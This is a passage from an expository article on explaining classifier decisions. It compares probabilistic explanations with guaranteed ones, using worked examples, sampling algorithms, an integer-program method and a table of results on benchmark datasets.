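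A full guarantee needs 251 features. Feature 1 must be one of them, because the others add up to only 999. With only feature 1 fixed, the score could still drop to 1,000, so the explanation needs 250 more features. Any 250 of the others will do, so the ones it includes matter no more than the 749 it leaves out.

Now suppose that only feature 1 is fixed, and that each other feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decision stays the same if at least 250 of the other 999 features are 1. The average number of 1s is 499.5, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a total below 250 is almost impossible. Subercaseaux and colleagues state that the decision stays the same with probability at least 0.999999. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely such a total is to fall far from its average, gives a stronger guarantee that the chance of a different decision is below 10⁻⁵⁴.

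The effect also appears in the five-feature example with independent, uniform features. Fixing feature 1 raises the probability of rejection from 95.1% to 99.8%. If 99% is good enough, feature 1 explains the rejection by itself, although it isn't in the smallest guaranteed explanation, {2, 3}. Fixing only feature 2 lowers the probability to 93.3%, because its low value brings the score closer to the lower threshold. Adding a feature to a probabilistic explanation can therefore lower its probability below the required level, whereas a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

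### Sorting and sampling

For a classifier with one threshold and uniform, independent yes/no features, sorting again finds the best features to fix. Subercaseaux and colleagues rank each feature by how far flipping its value would move the score toward the other class. This shift is negative if the observed value already counts against the decision. Among all sets of k features, fixing the k highest-ranked gives the highest probability that the decision stays the same.

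In one of their examples, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and the classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a score of 6. The ranking numbers are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so the method fixes features 1, 3 and 4 in that order:

| Features fixed | Probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| {1} | 50% |
| {1, 3} | 87.5% |
| {1, 3, 4} | 100% |

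Finding the smallest explanation for an exact δ requires both the order and a way to tell when the probability reaches δ. Computing the probability exactly means counting the combinations of the free features' values that preserve the decision. This is #P-hard even for linear models, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

Estimating the probability is much easier. About 26,500 random samples are enough to get within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features there are. The estimate is inconclusive only when the true probability is very close to δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore pick the target at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, where ε is a small allowed error, so that it is unlikely to be very close to any probability the algorithm has to check. A binary search with fresh samples at each step then finds the smallest k that reaches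 the target.

The running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and 1/γ, where γ is the allowed chance that the algorithm fails. The method can still be slow, since with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, its formula requires more than 100 million samples per step. Someone who has to promise at least 95% can draw the target δ from between 95% and 97%. But for some linear models, raising δ slightly multiplies the minimum explanation size by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

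These results depend heavily on the features being independent and uniform. If each of the 999 small features were 1 only 20% of the time, fixing feature 1 would preserve the decision in fewer than one in a thousand draws. If each were 1 half the time but all 999 always had the same value, fixing feature 1 would preserve the decision in 50% of draws.

Sorting can also pick the wrong feature when the probabilities differ, as Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 2, both equal 1, and the score must be at least 5. If the first feature equals 1 in 99% of cases and the second in 50%, sorting fixes the first, and the score reaches 5 with a probability of only 50%. Fixing the second instead would raise that probability to 99%.

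### Setting the length in advance

Koriche and colleagues let the user choose a maximum length k, then search for the best explanation within that limit. Their explanation is a linear formula rather than a set of fixed values. It has at most k nonzero weights and must match the model's output exactly for the input being explained. In their example, a bank offers a customer an interest rate of 8%, and the formula attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model, but it first converts all the features to yes/no values.

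The ideal formula would have the lowest relevance error, which for a classifier is the probability that a random input gets a different decision from the original input even though the formula gives both the same value. Minimizing this error is too hard for large models, so Koriche and colleagues minimize the formula's average squared error on random inputs near the original. They prove that a low squared error ensures a low relevance error if k is small and the inputs stay close enough to the original.

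Two methods find the formula. One is a mixed integer program with a 0/1 variable u_j for each weight w_j. The constraint −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j allows a weight to be nonzero only if u_j = 1, and Σ u_j ≤ k limits the formula to k nonzero weights. The other method, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then keeps k of them and sets the rest to zero. It also corrects the remaining weights so that the formula still matches the model's output.

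They tested both methods on neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each, k = 5 and a limit of 120 seconds for the solver, Gurobi. The results for the eight classification datasets were:

| Dataset | Yes/no features | Inputs with proven optimum | Relevance error, integer program | Relevance error, thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 10 of 10 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
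| COMPAS | 20 | 10 of 10 | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Postoperative | 23 | 10 of 10 | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Heart Disease | 37 | 10 of 10 | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Adult | 42 | 10 of 10 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Nomao | 149 | 2 of 10 | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Speed Dating | 180 | 0 of 10 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| Musk | 644 | 0 of 10 | 10.2% | 10.3% |

Across the 16 datasets, the solver proved optimality for all 100 inputs with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of the 60 with 149 or more. No dataset had between 70 and 148 features, so the tests don't show exactly where the solver starts to fail. Thresholding took at most about 0.14 seconds on average, although it ran on a graphics processor and the solver didn't. Its squared error was at most 6% higher than the solver's.

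A proven optimum has the lowest squared error on the 5,000 sampled inputs, but not necessarily the lowest relevance error. This is why thresholding could do better on COMPAS and Heart Disease, even though the solver found the optimum for every input.

### What a probability can hide

A five-term formula is easy to read, but on Nomao more than a fifth of the random inputs that matched it got a different decision. Someone who wants a guarantee can also object that such percentages depend on how the researchers chose the random inputs.

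Koriche and colleagues flip each yes/no feature independently, with a probability of about 27% in the tests above. But they split most numerical features into four ranges, each with its own yes/no feature, and exactly one of the four should be "yes". After random flips, this is true only about 40% of the time. Their California Housing dataset has eight such numerical features, so fewer than one in a thousand of the random inputs could describe a real place. Critics of worst-case guarantees object to impossible combinations of features, but almost all of these random inputs are impossible combinations too.

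Even with a realistic distribution, rare exceptions can matter. In another example by Koriche and colleagues, a bank approves a loan, and two conditions explain the approval with an error of 2%. If 50,000 applicants meet both conditions, the bank turns down about 1,000 of them. The rejected applicants may all share a trait, such as a recent bankruptcy, that the explanation doesn't include.

A low probability of exceptions also doesn't protect against people who choose their inputs deliberately. In the example with 1,000 features, random sampling would almost never find an exception, but constructing one is easy. Setting every feature except the first to 0 gives a score of 1,000, well below the threshold.

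A full guarantee is therefore worth the extra length when someone will rely on the explanation holding in every case, or might try to exploit exceptions to it. "Feature 1" is a better answer than a list of 251 features for a person who only wants to know what mattered most, as long as it comes with the probability that it holds and the distribution used to calculate that probability.

### Keeping the guarantee but narrowing the domains

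A compromise is to guarantee the decision for every input within narrower domains. Suppose each domain in the five-feature example shrinks to its middle 80%, so that feature 1 ranges from 1 to 9, features 2 and 3 from 0.7 to 6.3, and features 4 and 5 from 0.3 to 2.7. With feature 1 fixed at 5, the score stays between −8 and 8, within the thresholds of ±8.2. Fixing one feature instead of two is therefore enough to guarantee the decision within these domains.

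But narrowing the domains means the guarantee covers far fewer inputs. If the features are uniform and independent, the classifier rejects 99.8% of the inputs with feature 1 at 5, but only 41% of those inputs lie within the narrower domains. The share of inputs excluded grows with the number of features. With 100 independent features, cutting off the most extreme 1% of each feature's values excludes 63% of all inputs.

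Rules that describe which combinations can occur are a better way to narrow the problem, because they exclude no genuine cases. But they don't always shorten the explanation. In the example with 1,000 features, a rule that at least 250 of the small features are 1 would reduce the explanation from 251 features to one. A rule that at least 249 of them are 1 wouldn't shorten it, because the score could still fall one point short unless 250 of them were fixed.

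Narrower domains also add hidden conditions to the explanation. "Feature 1 is 5" guarantees the rejection only if the other four values lie within their ranges, so the reader needs to know those ranges too. A program can check each new case against the ranges and warn the user when the guarantee doesn't apply. It can't do this for a probabilistic explanation, which doesn't identify the exceptions.
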